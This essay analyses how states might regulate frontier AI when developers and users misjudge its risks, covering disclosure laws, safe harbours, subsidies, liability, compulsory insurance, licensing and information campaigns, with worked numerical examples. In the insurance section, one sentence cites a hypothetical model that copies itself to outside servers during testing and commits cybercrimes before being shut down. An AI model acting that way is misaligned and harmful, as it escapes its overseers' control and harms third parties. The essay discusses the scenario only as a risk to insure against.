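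Developers may not bother to avoid these laws. Publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, and customers might distrust a company that cut back a model to escape disclosure. The fines are also small enough that a developer might find it easier to break the law than to avoid it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

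### Rules that cost careful developers little

A developer that already exceeds a floor only has to prove that it does, but this can still be a burden if several authorities want the same proof in different forms. A *safe harbour* reduces the burden by treating a developer as compliant if it meets another recognised standard. In Illinois, a developer that already publishes the required information in a model card (a standard document describing a model) doesn't need to file a separate report. The state can also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document, provided that it requires outside audits and its incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. Another Illinois bill would have accepted developers that agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models.

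The condition about strictness is essential because the least careful developers will be the keenest to use a safe harbour that is weaker than the rule it replaces. Illinois' federal option may also have little to apply to at first. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws up to November 2026 as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

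*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) gives a more general version of this approach, called *asymmetric paternalism*. Such a policy greatly benefits people who would otherwise make a mistake and places very little burden on people who wouldn't. The usual example is a default that people can change. Korobkin describes asymmetric paternalism as a response to the airbag problem, since the state helps people choose but lets them decline the help.

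Suppose 100 businesses use an AI agent that asks for approval before it makes a large payment. Forty of them underestimate how often the agent makes mistakes, and the approval step would save each of them 25 units. The other 60 have good controls of their own. The step would cost each of them 15 units if the law made it compulsory, but only 1 unit if they could switch it off.

| Policy | Benefit to the 40 | Cost to the 60 | Net benefit |
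|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory approval step | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Approval step on by default | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

If only 10 businesses were mistaken, making the step compulsory would cause a net 1,100 units of harm, while the default would still produce 160 units of benefit. The regulator can therefore adopt the default without knowing how many businesses are mistaken, which is useful because surveys of beliefs about AI are unreliable.

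However, the businesses that most need the approval step are the most likely to turn it off. In this example, the default would still do better than the compulsory step if only 8 of the 40 left it on, but the margin would be smaller if switching it off caused losses to the businesses' suppliers or customers. Asymmetric paternalism corrects internalities, which are harms that people mistakenly do to themselves. A developer that saves money by ignoring strangers' losses isn't making that kind of mistake, and it would opt out immediately. Defaults therefore suit deployers and users better than they suit the companies that the state laws cover.

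### How serious the danger of over-regulation is

Trade groups object most to the number of different rules. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could make some services withdraw from a state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California but 72 hours in New York, and that Illinois also requires audits.

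The argument about small businesses is persuasive for state AI laws in general, since a $5 million compliance cost is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 1 per cent for one that earns $500 million. It is much weaker against the frontier laws, which exempt nearly all small companies. The CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

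Congress could replace the state rules with one federal rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text barred states from adding their own substantive duties in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. By December, one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The federal rule would then be a minimum for states as well as for developers. States could set stricter rules, but the change would do little to make the rules uniform, because a developer that releases one model nationwide would still have to satisfy the strictest state.

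Economists and computer scientists worried about over-regulation before any of these laws existed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. A company can take safety precautions, which are slow and costly, or skip them and work s times as fast. If the winner skipped them, a disaster destroys its winnings with probability p.

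When the prize is large enough for the cost of precautions not to matter much, two careful companies produce one prize in a given time, and two reckless ones produce s(1 − p) on average. Recklessness is therefore better for the companies as a group if p is below 1 − 1/s. But each company wants to beat the other, so both tend to skip precautions until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

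- Below a 33 per cent chance of disaster, companies skip precautions, and the group gains from the extra speed.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, companies skip precautions although the group would do better if both were careful.
- Above 78 per cent, companies take precautions without any rule.

Penalising all unsafe behaviour helps in the middle range but reduces welfare in the lowest one, because it slows down a race that is worth the risk. A regulator can't easily tell which range a new technology is in. Han and colleagues propose letting two companies choose whether to agree to work safely, and penalising only a company that breaks the agreement. In their simulations of short races, this voluntary approach improved outcomes in the middle range without reducing welfare in the lowest one.

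In the model, a one-in-three chance of disaster is acceptable because the only victim is the company that took the risk. If a disaster also did nine times as much damage to other people as the prize is worth, the first boundary would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent, and most of the supposed over-regulation would become justified. The model also leaves out the benefits of faster progress to people other than the companies, which would push the boundary back up. So the argument against strict rules depends on the size of the externality, which is what AI experts disagree about most.

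The commitments are also weaker when some companies refuse to make them. In the model, companies willing to commit work safely only if their rival also agrees, and race otherwise. Illinois' law keeps part of the idea but doesn't let large developers refuse. Each must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine those that don't follow theirs. The state avoids choosing one safety level for all developers, but developers have a reason to promise little, because an ambitious framework is easier to violate.

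Han and colleagues say regulators cannot target their rules well because of an old problem with new technologies. Regulators can't predict a technology's effects until people depend on it, and by then changing course is hard. This is also a reason to start early, since it is often easier to relax a rule that proves too strict than to withdraw a product people already depend on.

A regulator could instead pay specialists to find out how the developers differ. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to include licensed private inspectors, who choose whether to invest in good methods of detecting unsafe work. If the government pays inspectors only for the violations they catch, good inspectors lose their income, because companies that expect close scrutiny behave safely and leave no violations to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they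 miss a violation they should have found. In their model, this balances safety and speed better than direct regulation when the risks are uncertain, although it still slows some low-risk projects.

Illinois will use a third scheme, in which the developer pays its auditor a fee that can't depend on the result. This stops the developer from buying a favourable report. But in Bova and colleagues' model, inspectors have no reason to invest in better methods if good and bad inspectors are paid the same, so the quality of the audits may depend on how much auditors value their reputations.

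## Taxes, subsidies and liability, and what is left without them

The most direct way to correct too little precaution is to change its price. In the testing example, a developer with a λ of 0.5 does 1.5 units of testing when it should do 2.5. The last of those 2.5 units would cost 10 and prevent 10 units of harm, but the developer expects it to prevent only 5. With a subsidy of 5 per unit, the developer does 2.5 units and the total cost falls from 53 to 50, the same as if the developer had known the risk. Adjusting public testing without a subsidy saved only 0.06.

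The subsidy that closes the gap is

subsidy = (1 − βλ) × marginal harm avoided by x

where β is the share of the harm that reaches the developer, and the marginal harm is taken at the best level of precaution. If the developer bore only 40 per cent of the harm, the subsidy would have to be 8.

With the subsidy in place, underestimation no longer justifies extra public testing. The best level of g returns to 2.5. The developer's last unit of testing now costs society exactly what it is worth, so crowding it out does no harm. The example suggests how Johansson-Stenman's rules for corrective taxes and for public provision fit together. A regulator should adjust public provision for misperception only to the extent that it can't correct the effects of the misperception with a tax or subsidy.

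A tax on a harmful product works the same way. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) studies people who buy too many potato chips because they give too little weight to later damage to their health. The model is about self-control, but O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that it can also describe people who are too optimistic about the damage. Suppose an AI agent does a task worth 12 to a business. The task costs 5 and carries an expected loss of 10, so the business shouldn't use the agent. With a λ of 0.5, the business counts only half of the expected loss, sees a total cost of 10, and uses the agent anyway. A tax of 5 per task raises the cost it sees to the true figure of 15, so it stops.

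O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose a high tax and a cheap licence that exempts the holder from it. People who overeat on impulse can plan sensibly in advance, so only those who really value the product would buy a licence. The licence wouldn't help with AI risk, because a business that underestimates a danger today will also underestimate it when deciding whether to buy a licence for next year.

### One rate for people with different beliefs

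A single subsidy can't suit every developer if their beliefs differ. Suppose half of the developers in the testing example have a λ of 0.5 and should get a subsidy of 5, while the other half have accurate beliefs and should get nothing. A small subsidy still does much more good than harm. At a rate of 1, it saves 1.08 at each developer that underestimates the risk and wastes 0.08 at each that doesn't. The waste is small because the well-informed developers were already testing until the next unit was barely worth its cost, while the others were leaving out testing worth much more than it cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin find the same imbalance for taxes on unhealthy food.

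The best single rate is 2.95, which reduces the average loss from mistaken beliefs from 1.5 to 0.61. This rate is a weighted average of 0 and 5, with more weight on the mistaken developers because they respond more strongly to each unit of subsidy. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) similarly finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the best tax is higher than the average distortion it corrects. In other cases, the unbiased group gets more weight. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, half of the buyers slightly underweight all costs, including the tax. The best tax would be 33 per cent for those buyers and zero for the rest, but the best single tax is 14.9 per cent, a little below the midpoint.

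An average is much less useful when some people underestimate a risk and others overestimate it. If λ were 0.5 for half of the developers and 1.5 for the other half, the right subsidies would be 5 and −5, and the best single rate would remove only about a tenth of the loss.

People may also fail to notice the tax. If m is the share of a tax that a person takes into account, Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, show that the best single rate in a simple case is

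tax = average of (harm × m) / average of m²

If everyone noticed only a quarter of the tax, the best rate would be four times the harm. But in experimental data on American sales taxes, attention varies so much between people that the best rate is only 1.3 times the harm. A higher rate would correct the behavior of inattentive people but overcharge attentive ones. A large AI developer has accountants who will notice every charge, while a small firm that pays for an AI agent as part of a software package may not notice the tax.

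A single price works better when developers differ in risk than when they differ in belief. In the earlier example of developers A, B and C, the ideal levels of safety were 2, 4 and 12, each developer did half of its ideal, and the best single floor, 3, reduced the total loss only from 20.5 to 19. A subsidy of 3 per unit would raise their levels to 4, 5 and 9 and reduce the loss to 7. The subsidy does better because it also gives C, the most dangerous developer, a reason to do more, while the floor does not affect C, which already exceeds it.

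Charging for expected harm would work even better. If each developer paid half of the expected harm its model still posed, all three would choose their ideal safety levels, because each unit of safety would cut C's bill by much more than A's. The regulator would need only one rate, but it would have to measure each developer's risk. If it could do that, it could just as well set a separate floor for each developer.

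### What public money costs

These figures treat a subsidy as a costless transfer from taxpayers to developers. If raising each unit of money instead wastes 0.3, then paying a subsidy of 5 per unit on 2.5 units of testing means raising 12.5, which wastes 3.75 to save 3. The table holds public testing at 2.5 and compares some alternatives.

| Policy | Developer's testing | Total cost before waste | Waste | Total cost |
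|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 1.5 | 53.0 | 0 | 53.0 |
| Subsidy of 2.1 per unit, the best rate | 1.9 | 51.0 | 1.2 | 52.2 |
| Subsidy of 5 per unit | 2.5 | 50.0 | 3.75 | 53.75 |
| Charge of 5 for each unit below 2.5 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

The best subsidy has a net gain of 0.78, about a quarter of what the full subsidy would achieve if public money were free. Most of the waste comes from paying the developer for the 1.5 units of testing it would have done anyway. If the state could pay only for additional testing, the best rate would be 3.3 and the net gain would be 2. But a developer that knew this would have a reason to claim it had planned no testing.

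The charge in the last row gives the developer the same incentive as the full subsidy without costing taxpayers anything. A charge on each unit below a higher benchmark would also raise money, which could replace some other tax. If raising public money is costly, a charge is clearly better here than a subsidy, although economists often treat the two as interchangeable because both change the price of the next unit. But developers will lobby harder against a charge, and some may leave the market.

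### Obstacles to pricing AI risk

AI risk has no unit that a state could tax the way it taxes petrol by the litre. If the state subsidised each week of safety testing, developers could claim more money by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety work or by testing slowly. If the state taxed harm as it occurred, it would collect nothing from a dangerous model until the disaster had happened.

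AI use is easier to measure. Some researchers have proposed a token tax, a surcharge on the text a model processes or produces, which sellers would collect from customers. It would discourage use without making models safer. Suppose a careful developer's model does 1 unit of harm per million tokens and a careless rival's does 9. A tax of 5 per million tokens on both would overcharge the careful developer's customers and undercharge the rival's, and neither developer could lower the tax on its model by improving its safeguards.

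The right tax also depends on where people use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model many sectors that can adopt a new technology while society is still learning how dangerous it is. When firms ignore part of the damage, regulating all sectors alike helps but generally can't achieve the best outcome. A tax rate suited to an AI system that writes advertisements would be far too low for one that controls a power grid. If a government can't charge different rates, it might do better to keep AI out of the most dangerous uses until it knows more.

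Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological growth can be a reason for slower adoption, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In a simplified example, a technology would produce 10 this year and 20 next year. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case next year's damage would be three times that year's output. Society can adopt it now, irreversibly, or wait a year and learn whether it is safe. Adopting now is worth 10 + 20 − 0.2 × 60, or 18, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16. If the technology would produce 40 next year, adopting now is worth 26 and waiting is worth 32. Faster growth raises the damage as well as the benefit, while waiting still gives up only this year's 10.

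Developers can also easily avoid a tax on training models within a country by training them elsewhere. A tax on sales to the country's residents is harder to avoid, but it doesn't cover a foreign criminal's use of a model to attack the country's hospitals.

Finally, legislators may refuse to tax risk. The main American laws on frontier AI use disclosure duties, audits and fines, and none of them includes such a tax. When people underestimate a danger, the voters whose mistakes justify a corrective tax have the least reason to support it. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* finds that when consumers with poor self-control vote on a tax, the resulting rate is typically below the best one.

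### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

If a regulator can measure precaution, it can either charge a price and let developers choose how much to do, or fix the amount and let the cost be whatever it turns out to be. With perfect information, the two give the same result. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure of the producer's costs. His formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

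Δ = σ²B″ / 2C″² + σ² / 2C″ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises with each unit of precaution, and B″ is how quickly marginal benefit changes, which is negative because each further unit adds less benefit. A price is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and a quantity is better if the reverse is true.

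In the testing example, each additional unit of testing raises the developer's marginal cost by 4 and reduces the marginal benefit by 2. Suppose the developer tests only because of the price, and the regulator's error about marginal cost has a standard deviation of 2. Setting a price is then better than setting a quantity by 4 × (4 − 2) / 32, or 0.25. If testing turns out to be expensive, the developer does less of it, but society loses little because the missing units were only slightly more valuable than the ones it did. If each unit instead reduced the marginal benefit by 12, setting a quantity would be better by 1, because even a small shortfall in testing would do a lot of damage.

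Reducing some AI risks probably has steep benefits of this kind. If a criminal needs only one way around a model's safeguards, closing nine out of ten gaps prevents little harm, and closing the tenth prevents most of it. Weitzman's example of steep benefits is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the government offered airlines a price for each flight, it might get too few planes, which would be disastrous, or extra ones, which would be useless, so it should order the number it needs.

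However, a catastrophe can be enormous without making the benefits steep. If each week of testing reduced the chance of losing 1,000,000 units by 1 in 100,000, every week would be worth 10 units. The regulator should then set a price of 10 units a week and let developers decide how long to test. The case for a fixed requirement depends on whether falling slightly short is much worse than meeting it, which the size of the disaster alone doesn't determine.

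Several of Weitzman's other points favour quantities for frontier AI:

- The formula assumes that costs and benefits vary independently. If the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to test, the advantage shifts towards a quantity, because a price leads developers to cut testing when it matters most.
- Prices do well with many producers whose costs differ, because those with low costs do more of the work. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods. The argument is stronger for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI agents.
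- Inspectors may be able to check whether a company has taken a step but not measure how much good it did. Weitzman's example is a mine whose pollution seeps into the ground. Officials can't easily record the seepage, but they can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

Misperception is another reason to prefer quantities to prices. In Weitzman's model, producers know their own costs and respond predictably to a price. If a regulator doesn't know developers' λ, it can't predict how much testing a given subsidy will produce, whereas a requirement produces the same amount whatever they believe. Farhi and Gabaix extend Weitzman's comparison to people whose misperceptions differ. In the notation used earlier, a uniform requirement is better than a uniform tax or subsidy if the standard deviation of the rates developers need is more than r times that of their ideal levels of precaution.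 A, B and C need subsidies of 1, 2 and 6, their ideal levels are 2, 4 and 12, and r is 1, so a uniform subsidy is better. If their beliefs also differed widely, a requirement might be better.

Countries may also choose differently. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that his original test still applies when governments act independently and each compares its own marginal benefit with its own marginal cost. If a country would suffer a tenth of the harm from a global AI disaster, its marginal benefit curve is therefore only a tenth as steep as the world's. It could reasonably choose a price even when a fixed requirement would be better for all countries together.

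### What liability can correct

Liability also puts a price on harm, but a court sets the price after the loss is known, which avoids much of the measurement problem. Liability also corrects for customers' mistakes. In the earlier example, customers who perceived half of the risk preferred an unrepaired model at 100 to a repaired one at 106. If sellers have to compensate customers for the expected harm of 10, the unrepaired model costs 110 to supply. Customers then choose the repaired model because it is cheaper, even if they know nothing about the defect.

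Liability doesn't correct the developer's own misjudgment of the risk. If the developer itself sees only half of the risk, it expects to pay 5 in compensation and won't spend 6 on the repair. The developer in the testing example already bears all of the harm, as it would under full liability, and still does only 1.5 units of testing. A court could in theory double the damages for a developer with a λ of 0.5, but it would have to establish what the company believed before the accident, and the same rule would make a well-informed rival too cautious.

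Developers may also be *judgment-proof*, or unable to pay for the full harm they might cause. Suppose a developer with assets of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 of damage. Society's expected loss is 1,000, but the developer's is only 100, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that costs 300 and halves the chance of disaster would save society 500 and the developer 50, so even a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs wouldn't buy it. Limited assets can also slightly encourage precautions, since the money a firm spends on them is money its victims could otherwise have claimed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this effect matters less as the harm becomes less likely, so it does little to correct the problem for rare catastrophes.

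Steven Shavell's 1984 article *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* compares the weaknesses of liability and regulation. Liability is too weak if injurers can't pay or victims don't sue, and regulation is too crude because officials don't know each firm's risk. Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, and that the required safety standard should then be lower than under regulation alone. To illustrate, suppose developers A, B and C have accurate beliefs but liability makes them bear only half of the harm.

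| Policy | Best floor | Safety at A, B and C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | 1, 2, 6 | 20.5 |
| Floor alone | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 28 |
| Both | 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 19 |

Without liability, the developers do only what the floor requires, so the regulator has to set the floor high enough to restrain C, and A wastes a lot of effort meeting it. Liability leads C to reach 6 without being required to, so the floor can be lower.

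Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that measures applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. He concludes that AI regulation should respond to new information. His argument is convincing for harms that are small enough for companies to pay for and common enough to learn from, but less so for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

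It may matter less which company in the supply chain is liable. An extension of Tsoy's model makes the developer liable for accidents, instead of the firms that use its AI, and gives similar results. This presumably depends on the companies being able to pass costs to one another through the fee they negotiate. Third parties harmed in an accident have no part in that negotiation, so the law still has to make at least one company liable to them.

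The law on AI liability is unsettled. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a patient injured in a cyberattack might have a claim, while the hospital would have to rely on other laws for its own losses. In the United States, senators introduced opposing bills in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability rules, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models.

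### Insurance as a visible price

Compulsory insurance can help both with companies that can't pay for the damage and with those that underestimate the risk. Suppose the law required the developer with assets of 10,000 to insure against the whole loss of 100,000. If the insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be 1,000 without the safeguard and 500 with it. Spending 300 on the safeguard would therefore save the developer 500 in premiums. That holds even if its managers think the disaster is imaginary, because the developer must pay the premium every year whether or not a disaster happens. But the developer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, since it costs 1,000 and protects the company from an expected loss of at most 100.

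Requiring developers to hold more assets is another remedy for the judgment-proof problem, and in some models it works better than insurance. It would help much less when developers underestimate the risk, because they don't expect to lose the assets.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can easily increase it, since a company that no longer bears its losses has less reason to avoid them. The insurer has to offset this by inspecting safety work, adjusting premiums, refusing careless customers or paying for safety research. American car insurers, for example, have jointly funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. The article also cites studies of environmental damage, including one of drilling companies, which found that firms took too little care when bankruptcy limited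 their losses and that compulsory insurance could help.

The article concludes that insurers can do the most good for large, rare accidents that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. One of its examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. For ordinary faults, customers and reputation already put some pressure on the developer. The article recommends a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that normal policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer owned by its policyholders would provide the cover. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since that insurer would have little reason to challenge it. The author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it didn't fund the research.

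Competition between insurers can push premiums too low, which is an argument for having a single insurer. Suppose one insurer puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.02 per cent. They would charge 1,000 and 20 for the same cover, and the developer would choose the second. The safeguard would then reduce the developer's premium by only 10, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, and for a disaster that has never happened they have no past claims against which to check their estimates. A single insurer has no incentive to undercut, but its estimate might still be wrong. If the developers owned it, they might all be too optimistic about the risk.

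Insurance has other limits. The premium affects behaviour only if the insurer can see what the developer does, and some insurers have encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or to hide information that might help a victim sue. Cover also has to be large enough. If the biggest available policy were 40,000, the safeguard would save the developer 200 in premiums and 50 in its own expected losses, which is still less than the 300 it costs. Criminals can't insure the harm they intend to do, so if someone used a model to attack hospitals, insurance would influence the developer's safeguards only to the extent that the law made the developer liable.

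### What the regulator needs to observe

Without corrective taxes or subsidies, a regulator can still inform people, provide public measures, require particular precautions or license models before release. The table ranks these by how much the regulator has to know, starting with the least.

| Instrument | What the regulator must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The risk | People may not believe it, and it doesn't make them care about others' losses |
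| Public provision | The risk, its own costs and how people respond on average | It replaces cheap private precautions with expensive public ones |
| Mandate | Typical risks and costs, and whether each developer has complied | It fits unusual developers badly |
| Licensing | The risk of each model before release | It is slow, and a wrong decision can be very costly |

Providing information requires the least because developers with accurate beliefs can each work out their own best level of precaution. If it fully corrected their beliefs in the testing example, it would save the full 3.

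Public provision does not require inspecting individual developers, but on its own it achieved almost nothing in the testing example. It is more useful for measures such as central DNA screening, which work regardless of what people believe.

A mandate needs more enforcement but can achieve much more. If all developers were like the one in the example, requiring 2.5 units of testing would save the full 3 without a subsidy. Even a requirement of 2 or 3 units would save 2.25, and the benefit would disappear only if the regulator was wrong by a whole unit in either direction. The regulator doesn't need to know λ, only whether the developer did the work. Compulsory insurance is a mandate that requires even less work from officials, who check that a policy exists while the insurer examines the developer.

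Licensing makes sense when models differ too much for one requirement to suit them all and an insurer can't be trusted to tell them apart. Guerreiro and colleagues propose two-stage licensing. The regulator first decides whether a developer can release a model immediately or must test it under controlled conditions. If a test is required, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow public release. In their economic model, this achieves the best outcome for society, while corrective taxes do not.

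Suppose a model would produce 20 units of benefit, but specialists see a 10 per cent chance that it would also do 300 units of harm. A trial costs 2 units and shows whether the model is harmful. On the specialists' estimate, immediate release is worth 20 − 30, or −10, and a ban is worth 0. A trial is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2, or 16, because the regulator withdraws the model if it proves dangerous. Sceptics who put the chance of harm at 1 per cent would also prefer the trial, which would be worth 17.8, compared with 17 for immediate release. Immediate release is better only if the chance of harm is below about 0.7 per cent.

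The two sides could therefore agree on a trial even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten, but only if the trial is cheap and informative. If it missed half of the harmful models, it would be worth only 2 on the specialists' estimate, and sceptics would prefer immediate release. A regulator that relies on licensing should therefore spend money on better tests before trying to find out what developers believe.

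## Informing the public, and what voters who misperceive a risk will accept

Accurate information corrects a mistaken belief directly, but it costs money to produce and spread, and learning about a danger can make people more anxious. Johansson-Stenman derives a rule for how much costly information a government should provide to reduce people's errors about risk. In the terms used here, such a rule says that a regulator should keep informing people until

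marginal cost of information = value of better precautions − increase in distress

If the message reassures people, distress falls and the last term adds to its value.

Suppose that the businesses that check their AI agents' payments have a λ of 0.25. One campaign would raise it to 0.5, and a second to 1. The first would save each business 28 units a week and the second only 7, because small mistakes about a risk cost little. If each campaign cost 10 units a week per business, the regulator should run the first and skip the second, even though businesses would still think the risk is half its actual size.

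How much a warning distresses people depends on whether they can do anything about the danger. In this example, managers with a λ of 0.25 or more keep checking until the harm they still expect is about 22, so a warning makes them check more but leaves them no more worried. People with no useful precaution to take only become more worried. A warning is therefore more useful when it comes with a precaution people can take.

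Information also works better than a single tax or subsidy when people's beliefs differ. When half of developers had a λ of 0.5 and half had a λ of 1.5, the best single subsidy removed only about a tenth of the loss, but an accurate message that everyone believed would remove all of it.

A warning that only alarms people lacks this advantage. If it raised every developer's λ by 0.5, the first group would reach 1 and the second would reach 2. The average loss would rise from 2.27 to 2.34 because the second group would waste even more on testing.

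A tax can also inform the public about a risk. The economist Villeneuve and a co-author study governments that use taxes partly to signal to a product's users what they know about its risks. But governments also tax to raise revenue, so people may not be able to tell whether a high tax on AI agents reflects the danger or the need for money.

### When people ignore or distrust the message

Viscusi complains that policymakers assume people are irrational when that helps justify intervening, but forget people's mental limits when a policy depends on how they respond. Policymakers can easily make this mistake with information campaigns, because the people who misjudged the risk also have to interpret the message.

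People may choose not to look at information about a risk. In an experiment on food choices, Nordström (2018) found that 46 per cent of subjects chose to ignore information about calories, and then ate more than they would have if informed. On average, subjects who could ignore the information consumed about as many calories as subjects who received none. A manager who likes the convenience of an unrestricted AI agent might avoid reading about its errors for similar reasons.

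A regulator can sometimes leave out the unwelcome details. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, a theoretical article, finds that recommending an action can be best for someone who dislikes information but could use it. A hospital might respond better to "install this update today" than to an estimate of how likely it is to be attacked. But a recommendation without reasons works only if people trust whoever makes it.

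Small probabilities are particularly hard to make believable. In *Misestimates of Risk As a Reason for Regulation*, Rasmusen points out that if an expert says a disaster is impossible, listeners can ask the expert to forfeit everything if it happens. An honest expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent may refuse that bet, because bad luck could ruin them. Listeners may therefore suspect that the expert chose 1 per cent to reassure them while avoiding blame. A developer that publishes a low but non-zero estimate of catastrophic risk faces the same suspicion.

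### Experiments with information about AI

A short warning can help when people are about to face a danger they can resist themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their beliefs or attitudes. Researchers randomly chose who would see a general warning first, and measured participants' views before and after the conversation. As the title reports, the warning helped protect people. This is good evidence because the researchers measured the harm itself, not just whether people remembered the warning. It may be weak evidence about dangers that are months away or that people can't resist on their own.

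Information can also change people's beliefs a lot even when it is unclear whether the new beliefs are more accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

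There was no comparison group, and people who go to such an event are unlikely to be typical. The new median is also far above the 20 per cent that the worried group gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, so some of the audience may have moved away from the experts' estimates instead of towards them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the Harvard question assumed that nobody would slow AI development.

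Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI models to try to persuade 14,779 people, and measured the effects on attitudes and on actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The models had sizeable effects on behaviour, but these did not correlate with their effects on attitudes. If warnings about AI work the same way, a campaign that changes people's attitudes to a risk might not change the precautions they take.

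The same caution applies to research on chatbots' health advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied how different ways of explaining the risks affect users' trust and their confidence in decisions. All participants saw the same example conversations, so differences in the chatbot's answers couldn't explain the results. But a user can trust a chatbot less and still not check its advice with a pharmacist. To apply the rule for information, a regulator would have to measure how often people check and how many errors they catch.

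### Incident reports and transparency duties

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois provide information mainly by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Few chatbot users will read these documents, which are more useful to insurers, journalists and companies choosing between models. These readers can pass on the important parts to others. Experts could also use the incident reports to count past cases and improve their estimates of the risk.

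But raw counts can mislead people. Suppose businesses give AI agents 1 million tasks in one year and developers report 10 incidents. The next year, the agents do 10 million tasks and developers report 30 incidents. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 3 per million tasks. Someone who heard only the counts would worry more about each task when they should worry less. A regulator should therefore publish usage figures alongside incident counts.

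Incident counts can also mislead people who compare developers. A careful developer that finds 20 of its 25 incidents looks four times as dangerous as a careless one that finds 5 of its 50. If customers punish the developer that reports more incidents, both companies have a reason to stop looking for them. Outside auditors could reduce this problem by checking how well each developer detects incidents.

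Reports of critical incidents also leave out much of what people need to know to protect themselves. A business deciding whether to check the payments its AI agent makes needs to know how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, and a report on a near-catastrophe is unlikely to include that. A published safety framework doesn't help much either, because it describes what a developer plans to do about severe risks, not how often its product fails.

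### Why voters may reject protection they need

When informing people about a risk fails, economists often recommend that the government require precautions or pay for them. Pauly and colleagues point out that politicians then have to please the same people whose mistaken beliefs caused the problem. Their analysis assumes that people hold these beliefs too strongly for new information to change them much.

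Suppose a measure costs each person 100 and reduces their loss from an accident by 20,000. The true chance of an accident is 1 per cent, so the measure is worth 200. Voters put the chance at 0.2 per cent, so they think it is worth 40. They won't buy it, and they will vote against a law that makes them buy it. Funding it with an equal tax wouldn't change their votes, because each of them would still pay 100 for something they value at 40.

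A tax in proportion to wealth can gain more support. Someone with less than 40 per cent of the average wealth would pay less than 40 towards the measure, and so would support it despite underestimating the risk. If wealth is unequal enough, these voters could help form a majority.

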